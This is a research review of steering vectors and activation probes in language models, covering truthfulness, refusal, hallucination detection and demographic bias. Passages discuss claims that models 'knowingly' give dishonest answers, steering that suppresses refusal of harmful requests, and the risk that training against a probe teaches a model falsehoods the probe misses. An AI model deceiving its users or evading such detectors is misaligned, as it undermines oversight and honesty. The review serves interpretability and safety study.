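The term *βv* is an optional fixed concept vector. Training adjusts the adapters to bring the adapted model's activations closer to the target, measured on response tokens only. Developers can then merge the adapters into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed without intervention.

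Zou and colleagues compared these methods on TruthfulQA. They took their training text from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so that the methods could not learn from the benchmark itself. The table shows how often the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between two instructions at the last token | 33.7% | 38.8% |
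| Fixed LAT vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Contrast vectors raised the accuracy of the larger model's answers to almost 54.2%, the best achieved by reading its activations. Prompting the model to be more truthful had not helped. But these results are weaker evidence for a single truthfulness direction than they first appear, because the fixed vector added only 3.1 points for the smaller model and 6.5 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came from methods that use a different vector for each input, which suggests that the effect of an instruction to be truthful depends a good deal on the question.

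Steering can also have a larger effect in one direction than the other. Zou and colleagues trained LoRRA to raise or lower immoral behaviour in text games, and scored two models over 30 games. The smaller model's immorality score rose from 100.2 to 110.0 with steering towards immorality and fell to 93.5 with steering away from it. The larger model's score rose only from 96.6 to 97.6 with steering towards immorality, but fell to 92.4 with steering away from it.

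### Average effects hide failures

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on a large share of inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets ask about a trait, such as whether the model would accept correction, and offer two answers labelled A and B.

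They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which subtracts the mean activation at the letter of the answer that doesn't show the trait from the mean activation at the letter of the answer that does. They added this vector at the last token with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and each time recorded the model's score for the trait answer minus its score for the other. They then fitted a straight line to these differences against the vector's strength. Its slope, which they call steerability, measures how much the preference for the trait answer rises as the vector gets stronger. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

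If the slope is 3 for half of the questions and −1 for the rest, the average is 1, which looks like a success even though steering makes half of the answers worse. Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely within every dataset, and that in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

The position of the answer explained part of the variation. The researchers had balanced the training data so that A and B were the trait answer equally often, but some vectors still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B. Which letter worked better differed between datasets. A vector whose effect depends on the letter is hardly a pure representation of a trait, and balancing the data more carefully can't fix this. Much of the variation had no known cause.

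Tan and colleagues then applied vectors extracted under the ordinary prompt to prompts in which the user asked for more or less of the trait. They also tried cases in which the system prompt asked for one thing and the user for the opposite. Datasets that were highly steerable under the original prompts tended to remain so under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean the same order). On average, though, steering worked less well under the new prompts, and for some traits it failed.

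Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on both. This is a problem because people usually want steering to make a model do something it wouldn't otherwise do. Choosing multiple-choice letters is also an artificial test, so these results might not carry over to free text.

### Layers, strength and fluency

Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. That consistency seems to depend on using a single method. Siu and colleagues searched for the best layer separately for each of their five methods and found that it usually differed between them. For making Llama 3.1 8B invent fewer facts, for example, the best layers for the five methods were 8, 10, 14, 16 and 24.

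For suppressing refusal with CAA, the search also returned strengths of opposite sign, −3 for Gemma-2-2B and +3 for Llama 3.1. If the vector represented refusal in both models, the same sign should have worked in both. Most likely, neither setting did much, since the models complied with only 1.8% and 4.2% of harmful validation prompts. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers about 50 combinations of layer and strength and normally returns the one with the best score, even if none works well.

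Strength also affects whether the output makes sense. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's preference for a concept from its utility, which here means the ability to write a coherent and relevant answer. The researchers take two matching answers to one prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is the ratio of their probabilities, and utility depends on the sum. (They convert both to log-odds, which doesn't affect the point here.)

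If the two reviews each have a probability of 0.02, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the sum is 0.04. Strong steering might change the probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.0001. The ratio rises to 9, which looks like excellent control, but the sum falls to 0.001, so the model will nearly always write something else. That could be another good review, so the sum is an imperfect measure, but it could also be gibberish, such as the paper's example, "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

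Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength at one fixed layer each in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Training adapters or a small part of the weights produced similarly shaped curves, so this loss of fluency isn't unique to adding vectors.

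They suggest that ordinary activations lie in a limited region of the space, and that strong steering pushes them outside it, where the later layers can't interpret them. Curves based on this idea usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the measurements. But the curve for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only weak support for this explanation over others.

How researchers obtain the vector matters at least as much as its strength. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, Gemma-2-9B scored 50% without steering and 53% with a difference-in-means vector. It scored 97–99% with vectors that Xu and colleagues trained directly to change its answers. A failed steering test may therefore mean only that the researchers chose a poor vector. Success with a trained vector is also hard to interpret, because training can find any change that produces the desired output,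 whether or not the unsteered model uses that direction.

### What else changes?

Siu and colleagues use the word entanglement for unintended changes in other behaviours. They steer three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and test them on 18 datasets. Their methods are LAT, ACE, CAA, PCA at a single layer, and difference in means with projection.

The researchers separately reduce two types of hallucination and two types of bias. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text the model receives, while extrinsic ones are claims that neither that text nor the training data supports. Implicit bias means relying on stereotypes when answering questions, and explicit bias means agreeing with toxic statements about a group.

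For harmful requests, the benchmark steers models in the unsafe direction and suppresses refusal. It doesn't test the opposite direction, because earlier work had found that adding a refusal vector makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful prompts. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how steering against harmful compliance would affect hallucination or bias.

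There are two main measures. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the datasets for the target:

- effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, steering has closed half of the gap to 100%, and its effectiveness is 50%. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all other datasets:

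- entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If four other scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(25/4), or 2.5 points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling.

Refusal was the easiest target to suppress. ACE and difference in means both exceeded 50% effectiveness on Llama and Qwen. No method reached 20% for bias, possibly because the models already scored well. Results for hallucination were inconsistent. Steering had essentially no effect on extrinsic hallucination in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, two methods improved accuracy by about half, but accuracy started so low that the chosen settings still avoided hallucination on only about 11% of the validation questions.

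The next table gives entanglement in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the harmful share of the squared change.

| Behaviour affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours, such as flattery | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
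| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Steering against hallucination changed bias scores by about 3 points, mostly for the worse. Steering against bias changed hallucination scores by about 2 points, with gains and losses nearly equal. These side effects were modest, but so were many of the intended effects. Side effects on social behaviours and moral judgement were larger, and someone trying to reduce hallucinations might not think to test for them.

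Some changes were again much larger than the average. Siu and colleagues report that social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and that suppressing refusal reduced accuracy on moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by as much as 25% to the right and 28% to the left. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made both Gemma and Llama hallucinate less, but moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. The figures for social behaviours are less reliable than the rest, because another language model judged the answers and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

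As a safeguard, the standard setting rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Another safeguard applies steering only when the prompt's activations resemble those for the target behaviour. This usually gave a better trade-off, but not for bias, where the prompts were so similar to ordinary instructions that steering switched on too often. Even with this safeguard, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it more likely to answer harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and less accurate on moral questions.

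### Does a vector isolate one concept?

None of the four tests checks for side effects. A direction could predict hallucination, change its rate, and be both necessary and sufficient for it, while also changing the political slant of the model's answers. Passing all four tests would show that the direction contributes to hallucination, but calling it "the hallucination vector" also implies that it does little else.

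Entanglement doesn't necessarily refute that claim, because two behaviours may share a cause. Refusing a harmful request and declining to flatter a user both involve not giving people what they want, so a vector that represents only that tendency could change both. This might be why suppressing refusal had such a large effect on social behaviours.

It explains the political shifts less convincingly. If avoiding hallucination were really connected to political opinion, Gemma and Llama should have shifted the same way. They shifted in opposite directions, which looks more like an accident of how each model arranges its concepts. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlap between concept directions causes the shifts, but their experiments don't test this. Steering too hard could also have damaged the models generally, but that should have hurt reasoning too, and reasoning scores changed by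 only about 1 point.

Even the choice of method can change the side effects of steering. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the CAA vector increased it. Both vectors were supposed to represent extrinsic hallucination, so at most one can have isolated it, and we couldn't identify which from the improvement in extrinsic hallucination alone.

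## Can internal representations reveal hallucinations?

A concept vector has to meet fewer requirements to detect hallucinations than to steer a model. If most of the answers a detector flags are hallucinations, it hardly matters whether adding the same vector would also shift the model's political opinions. Researchers have reported detection scores above 90%, some close to 100%, but the scores depend heavily on whether the model wrote the answers itself and whether the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

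### What the TruthfulQA result showed

The most striking evidence in 2023 came from Zou and colleagues' experiment on TruthfulQA. Averaged over the three sizes of Llama 2 chat model, accuracy was 32.3% when choosing the most probable option, 47.2% when using the model's ratings in words, and up to 60.7% when using LAT. The models are long out of date, but people still use the argument Zou and colleagues based on these results.

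They asked whether the models lacked the right answers or had them and failed to give them. They attributed the low standard score largely to the model "knowingly" giving answers that differ from its internal concept of truthfulness, which they called dishonesty. They also suggested that larger models may be less honest. The largest model's verbal ratings were far more accurate than the smallest model's, but its accuracy under standard scoring was slightly lower.

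The evidence for a general truthfulness direction is fairly good. Zou and colleagues extracted the direction separately from three sets of material: 50 science exam questions from ARC-Challenge; five question-and-answer examples written by the 13-billion-parameter model; and the six sample questions that accompany TruthfulQA, each with a false answer added by the same model. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, was 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% respectively. A direction that reflected only the style of science exams would probably not have worked so well on those questions.

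The evidence for dishonesty is much weaker. Standard scoring compares how probable the options are as text, without asking the model what is true. People repeat misconceptions so often that a false option can easily be the most probable continuation. Asking for a rating instead reduced the gap by about 15 points.

The benchmark also supplied LAT with the correct answer as one of the options, an advantage that a model answering an open question does not have. The experiment shows that the activations often distinguish a true answer from false ones when the model reads them, but not that the model could have produced the true answer unaided.

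Even the best version got about four questions in ten wrong. In those cases, either the model represented a falsehood as true or the direction failed to capture what the model represented. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because its only measure of what the model "believes" is the direction.

Zou and colleagues also built a lie detector that scores honesty at every token and layer. They ran it on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. The detector showed little dishonest activity when the model admitted to copying homework, and a good deal more when it denied killing someone. These examples are illustrations and don't measure how often the detector would be wrong.

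### Answers that the benchmark supplies

Most of the highest scores since then come from tests in which the model reads an answer it didn't generate. Beaglehole and colleagues tested their RFM detector on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. The RFM scored 93.8% using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic probes pooled over all layers scored 93.5%, LAT scored 77.3%, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text, scored 65.2%.

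The RFM's extra machinery therefore contributed little here, and LAT probably fell behind mainly because it uses hardly any labels.

The comparison with GPT-4o gave the probes an advantage, because they had training examples of what counts as a hallucination on this benchmark, while GPT-4o had only its instructions. On FAVA, another benchmark, the RFM's lead over GPT-4o was within the error bars. An early version of the study gives identical GPT-4o figures in two columns, which may be a copying error, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

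GPT-4o is also an old model to use as a judge. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life so that he could check their answers from memory. He then tested language models as judges of those answers, and the best reached an F1 of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. One man's biography is a narrow test, and the score isn't comparable with those on HaluEval, but it is a good reason not to treat 65.2% as the limit for judges without access to activations.

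*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest scores. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight so that they would run on a consumer graphics card. For each prompt, the benchmark supplied a true and a false answer. The model read the prompt with one of the answers, and a probe classified the activation at the last token.

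He compared the probes with three detectors that draw several new answers from the model and measure how much those answers differ. He also tried attention entropy, which measures how widely the last token's attention is spread over the text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Comparing new answers | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
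| HaluEval (questions with a source text) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

The probes work under these conditions, even on heavily compressed models. A probe with two hidden layers never beat the linear probe by more than 0.01, so the signal seems to be close to linear.

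However, overlap between the training and test data may explain the near-perfect scores. The simple-facts dataset draws on 30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 literary works and 8 planets. One true and one false statement for each would make 156 statements, but the dataset has 400 items. Unless the wording varied, many test statements must also have appeared in training.

On HaluEval, attention entropy in the first layer alone reached a score of 0.941 for Llama. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the source text supports the answer. This may be right, but the model has processed little of the text's meaning by the first layer. The high score could instead reflect a superficial difference between the true and false answers, such as their length, which a probe could also learn to use.

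The choice of layer matters less. Aiersilan gives each probe's score at its best layer, apparently chosen on the test questions, but he estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the scores by at most 0.02.

The detectors that compare new answers were near chance because they don't use the answers the benchmark supplies. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the benchmark supplies "Paris" once and "Berlin" once. For both items, these detectors have the model complete the same prompt several times, so their scores can differ only by luck. Aiersilan says this is a mismatch in the test, not an inherent weakness of sampling. Quoting 0.541 against 1.000 without that explanation is misleading.

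### A model's own answers

A deployed detector has to check what its own model writes, so the researcher must generate answers with that model, decide which are wrong, and record the model's activations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which studies questions in a mixture of Hindi and English, probes activations at two points. A probe at the last token of the prompt tests for a sign that the model may be about to hallucinate, and one at the last token of the answer tests whether the model represents the finished answer as faithful.

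Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested both positions on answers from three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams). They compared ordinary linear probes with their own method, which inserts a few trainable vectors into the prompt before the frozen model processes it. These vectors serve as token embeddings but need not correspond to real words.

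Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe together so that hallucinations become easier to detect from the activations. With five inserted vectors of 4,096 dimensions each, the method trains 24,577 numbers, of which 20,480 are for the vectors and 4,097 are for the probe, including its constant.

The next table gives AUROC. The middle columns cover the three Qwen3 models, with the detector trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. For the last two columns, Mrykhin and Malykh used Gemma 3 12B, trained the detector on two datasets and tested it on the third, which is named in the row.

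| Dataset | Linear, same dataset | PEP, same dataset | Linear, new dataset | PEP, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755–0.766 | 0.793–0.868 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.704–0.821 | 0.783–0.879 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| MedQA | 0.514–0.737 | 0.519–0.838 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

The inserted vectors helped reliably in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, the smallest model on MedQA, both methods were near chance. Training PEP for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K took about 27 hours, whereas fitting a linear probe to saved activations is quick.

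The linear probes are much less accurate here than in Aiersilan's study. Some of the difference must come from the models and questions, but a model's own mistakes are probably also harder to detect than mistakes written for a benchmark. Sampling favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. A false answer supplied by a benchmark may have a low probability under the model, which the probe can use to detect it.

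On new datasets, only PEP on TriviaQA did noticeably better than chance. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the three datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error for detectors to transfer between them. That seems plausible, since an arithmetic mistake has little in common with a wrong name. Even so, the results suggest that a detector trained on trivia and mathematics would be of little use in a hospital.

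### Individual words in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so readers need to know which parts to check. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained probes on long factual answers to score every token. The language model Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation in these answers as supported, unsupported or uncertain. The probes therefore learned to predict Claude's verdicts, including any mistakes.

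Liang and Wang tested the probes on similar long answers from Qwen2.5-7B and on medical and trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Theirs is one of the few studies that use generated text and also test on a different kind of data. They report AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96 on the medical and trivia answers, which would be strong evidence that probes transfer.

Their AUROC and accuracy columns contain the same figures to four decimal places, so one is probably a copy of the other. The figures for the medical answers are consistent with being accuracies, because combining them with each probe's precision and recall gives the same share of hallucinated tokens for both probes, about 2.9%. If so, a detector that never flagged a token would have an accuracy of 97.1% on this data, which is higher than either probe's (96.5% and 95.5%).

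The study's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the non-hallucinated tokens, a small neural network probe caught 77% of the hallucinated tokens in the medical answers and 69% in the trivia answers. Random guessing would catch 10%. The linear probe did almost as well on the medical answers, at 74%, but caught only 17% in the trivia answers. If these numbers are right, some of what the probes learned does transfer, and Aiersilan's finding that a linear probe is as good as a more complex one may not hold outside the training data.

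Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes to reduce hallucinations as well as detect them. It reports a 58% reduction on 999 held-out prompts from LongFact++, a collection of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. The company's figure combines the effects of training the model, in-context learning, intervening while the model writes and using more computation per answer. The test prompts came from the same collection as the rest, so the result doesn't show whether the probes work on other kinds of text. Training a model against a probe may also lead it to write falsehoods that the probe misses.

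### Do the probes detect falsehood?

A probe can score well without detecting falsehood if something else in the dataset correlates with falsehood. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case of this on RAGTruth, a popular dataset of model answers in which human annotators marked hallucinations.

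RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising a text, and turning structured data into prose. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore predict hallucinations to some extent just by recognising the task.

Suppose there are 100 answers from each of three tasks, and a rule flags only the data-to-text answers. It flags 86 of the 184 hallucinated answers (47%) and leaves 102 of the 116 sound ones unflagged (88%). For a detector with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or about 0.67. The rule gets this moderately good score even though it cannot distinguish between answers to the same task. Dubanowska and colleagues measured 0.71 on the actual test set, where the proportions differ.

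They compared this rule with several detectors that use the activations of Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP, then the leading method on RAGTruth, measures how much a model copies from the source text and adds from its own memory. SAPLMA is the classifier Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. The last column gives AUROC on SQuAD, a different set of questions about passages, for methods trained or tuned on RAGTruth.

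| Detector | RAGTruth, tasks mixed | RAGTruth, each task alone | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the task | 0.71 | 0.50 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40–0.64 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.55 |
| SAE features | 0.71 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.48 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.51 |

Every detector scored better on the mixed tasks than on most of the separate ones, and all were close to chance on SQuAD. ReDeEP needed careful tuning and still performed worse than the linear probe. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe that perfectly recognised the data-to-text task from the last token's activations. A detector could therefore easily rely on differences between tasks instead of detecting hallucination.

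Task type can't fully explain every good score on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses a separate observer model to read the answers, reports an AUROC of 0.894 with the tasks mixed and an average of 0.859 within tasks, a difference of only 0.035. The within-task figure may still be somewhat inflated, since it covers several models that hallucinate at different rates, and a probe might detect the writing style of the worst ones. But it is far above what Dubanowska and colleagues found within tasks.

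Truth probes also have an older problem with negation. As Dubanowska and colleagues recount, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" had apparently learned something closer to "true and contains no negation". Burns and colleagues' method, which is based on logical consistency, detected the negation itself. Both methods had found a property that coincided with truth in their training data.

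### Falsehood or unfamiliarity?

Familiarity with a subject is a harder confound to rule out than task type. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a probe that only detects obscurity would catch many hallucinations. But it would also flag true statements about a minor poet and miss false ones about Shakespeare.

One result from Mrykhin and Malykh fits this explanation well. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, their probes were more accurate at predicting errors before the model began its answer than linear probes were at detecting errors in the finished answer. Since there is no false statement to detect before the answer exists, the probes must be using something else, such as the difficulty of the question or how much the model learned about its subject. For a one-word trivia answer, the activations may already encode the word the model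 is about to write, but this is much less likely for a mathematics problem that takes many steps.

In the experiments with supplied answers, however, the same prompt about France can be completed with "Paris" or "Berlin". The subject is equally familiar in both cases, so familiarity with it can't explain why a probe separates them. The probe might instead detect how familiar the combination of subject and answer is, since "France" and "Paris" appear together much more often than "France" and "Berlin".

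TruthfulQA is a useful test of this version because its false answers are often familiar. Aiersilan's probes still scored at least 0.904 on it, but they were also trained on TruthfulQA and could have learned patterns in its answers. For example, the correct answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Zou and colleagues' direction, derived from science questions, avoids that problem, but its accuracy was only 56.8%, low enough that familiarity could easily have contributed.

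A direct test of whether a probe detects falsehood or familiarity would use true and false statements about both well-known and obscure subjects. A probe that detects falsehood should separate true from false statements within each group, while one that detects familiarity should only separate the well-known subjects from the obscure ones. None of these studies ran that test. I expect most current probes detect a bit of both.

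A detector of unfamiliarity is enough for some purposes. For example, a search assistant that uses one to decide when to look something up will avoid many errors. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrow targets, such as whether the model has learned about a given person or place, and whether its answer draws on the source text or on memory. This seems wiser than continuing to search for one direction that covers invented court cases, bad arithmetic and careless summaries. Failures to transfer would also be less surprising, since nobody would expect a detector of unknown names to find arithmetic errors.

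### Comparison with repeated sampling

Black-box detectors can look for hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times. If it gives a different birth year each time, it is probably guessing. Self-consistency methods measure this agreement directly, for example by counting how many answers match. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "He was born in 1932" and "1932" count as agreement, and then measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

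- semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose six of ten answers give 1932, three give 1935 and one gives 1941. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give 1932, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. A simple version needs only the outputs, but some versions also use token probabilities.

These methods can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten sampled answers, so the semantic entropy will be zero. A truth probe could in principle catch such a mistake, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between answers. This is the best argument for using activations, and the advantage should be greatest on the TruthfulQA benchmark.

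A fair comparison would use the model's own answers, score both kinds of detector on the same answers with the same labels, and train the probe on a different dataset. The last condition matters because a probe can overfit its training set, while repeated sampling needs no training labels. None of the studies above meets all three conditions. Aiersilan used supplied answers and did not run semantic entropy. Mrykhin and Malykh used the models' own answers, but compared their probes with the average probability of the answer's tokens and with asking the model once whether its answer was true.

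Dubanowska and colleagues also test a related probe, which predicts semantic entropy from activations without drawing extra samples. Its AUROC on the mixed RAGTruth tasks was 0.714, almost the same as that of the rule that flags one task. This result is weak evidence about semantic entropy itself, which might do better or worse than a probe that predicts it.

Liang and Wang compared their probes with the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, which had AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.51. A score of 0.30 is more informative than one of 0.51, because reversing the detector would raise it to 0.70. On the trivia answers, the model tended to be *more* certain about the hallucinated tokens than about the others. This surprising result suggests that measuring certainty about the next word is a poor substitute for checking whether whole answers agree.

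I think a probe trained on plenty of labelled examples from the right dataset will often beat repeated sampling, and that sampling is safer for questions unlike any in the training set. None of these studies has tested this properly. The probe clearly needs less computation. Aiersilan drew five or ten extra answers per question for the sampling methods, whereas a linear probe can use activations the model already computes while writing its answer.

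### How many alarms would be right?

Aiersilan's datasets contain nearly equal numbers of true and false answers. In real use, hallucinations may be far less common, in which case a much larger share of alarms would be false.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the hallucinations and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound answers:

- hallucinations caught: 90% of 50 = 45
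- false alarms: 10% of 950 = 95
- total alarms: 45 + 95 = 140
- share of alarms that are right: 45 / 140 = 32%

About two alarms in three are false. On a balanced benchmark with 500 hallucinated and 500 sound answers, the same detector, with the same AUROC, would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right.

The detector is still useful in the first case. Someone who checks the 140 flagged answers will find 45 of the 50 hallucinations, leaving only 5 among the 860 unchecked answers. But automatically deleting every flagged answer would remove 95 sound ones. For 80% of its flags to be correct while it still catches 45 hallucinations, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 11 of the 950 sound answers, or about 1.2%.

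The 5% rate is plausible, at least for individual tokens. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports that 673 of 11,914 tokens (5.6%) were hallucinated in a set of RAGTruth answers from Mistral 7B. On another dataset, the share was 29% for SmolLM2 and 59% for TinyLlama, two very small models.

Liang and Wang's trivia results show the same problem: only 39% of the alarms from their neural-network probe were correct, and only 12% of those from their linear probe. The example above also assumes 90% recall, but their best probe caught only 77% of the hallucinated tokens at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

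Even a single model's hallucination rate can vary widely with the task. Llama 3 8B hallucinated in 22% of its RAGTruth summaries and 88% of its data-to-text answers. About 72% of the example detector's alarms would be correct on the summaries, compared with 99% on the data-to-text answers. Anyone who deploys a probe therefore has to measure how often the model hallucinates on the intended task before choosing a threshold.

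## Can internal representations reveal bias that a model's answers hide?

A single answer rarely reveals bias, whereas checking one answer against the facts can expose a hallucination. If a biased model rejects a job applicant and gives a sensible reason, the bias becomes visible only when the same résumé succeeds under a different name. Developers also train models to avoid prejudiced remarks, so a model may give careful answers while still associating groups with traits.

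People who call a model "secretly biased" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **The model represents a protected attribute**, such as race or gender. Researchers can test this by training a probe to predict the attribute from activations.
- **The representation affects a decision.** Changing only the name on an application tests whether the attribute matters at all. Changing the activations tests whether a particular representation carries the effect.
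- **The effect is unfair.** No measurement of activations can settle this, because it depends on which differences ought to matter for the decision.

Representing an attribute is weak evidence of bias. Any model that uses "he" and "she" correctly has to represent gender somehow.

### StereoSet and the succinct answer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 chat models tended to give stock safety replies when a question touched on bias. In their example, adding "Answer as succinctly as possible" to the prompt produced a biased reply. They asked whether fine-tuning had removed the bias or only hidden it. The example suggests that the bias was hidden, but it is only an illustration, and asking for a short answer also leaves the model no room to qualify what it says.

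*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* looks for an internal concept of bias using StereoSet, a dataset that covers gender, profession, race and religion. It uses the dataset's stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements as contrast pairs for linear artificial tomography (LAT). It keeps only the vector from the race subset, which had the best data, and subtracts it in the model's intermediate layers. The steered model's replies stayed unbiased even with prompt suffixes that had changed the unsteered model's behaviour.

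The race vector also seemed to work on gender and occupation. In one example, the ordinary model wrongly linked "she" with "nurse", while the steered model answered correctly. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has a more unified representation of bias, but one example is weak evidence for that. The contrast pairs differ in how stereotypical they are, so the vector might represent how familiar a statement sounds. Such a vector would carry over from race to gender even if the model had no concept of unfairness.

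### Is an equal split the right target?

Zou and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for clinical vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary patients) about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. They counted how often the patient was a woman and how often the patient was a Black woman.

| Model | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 93% |
| Llama 2, no steering | 97% | 60% |
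| Llama 2, bias vector subtracted | 55% | 13% |

With stronger steering, mentions of women levelled off at 50%. Zou and colleagues argued that GPT-4's figures don't match real demographics, but they gave no prevalence figure, so we can't tell whether steering brought the model closer to the real proportion or replaced one error with another. We would also expect an even split if subtracting the vector had erased all the model's information about which sex gets the disease more often. Black women's share of the female patients fell too, from about 62% to about 24%, but we can't judge whether that is an improvement without knowing which patient population the vignettes are supposed to represent.

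An equal split between men and women is more clearly wrong for other conditions, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) note in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* that demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive results in every group, can make a medical model ignore clinical features that correlate with race. Real prevalence seems a better target for vignettes than an equal split. When a patient's notes are available, the model should reason from them and give much less weight to prevalence in the patient's group.

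Ahsan and Wallace tested both kinds of task on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, to predict patients' race from SAE features. The most predictive feature activated on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They then compared removing this feature with prompting the model to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of vignettes with a Black patient.

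| Condition | Original | Anti-bias prompt | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature had the larger effect every time. But this advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks, in which the models judged from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether someone in pain should get medication. Ahsan and Wallace varied only the stated race. Removing a whole set of race-related features changed the models' preference between "Yes" and "No" by only 2.9% at most. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap between races in four of five tests and over-corrected in the fifth.

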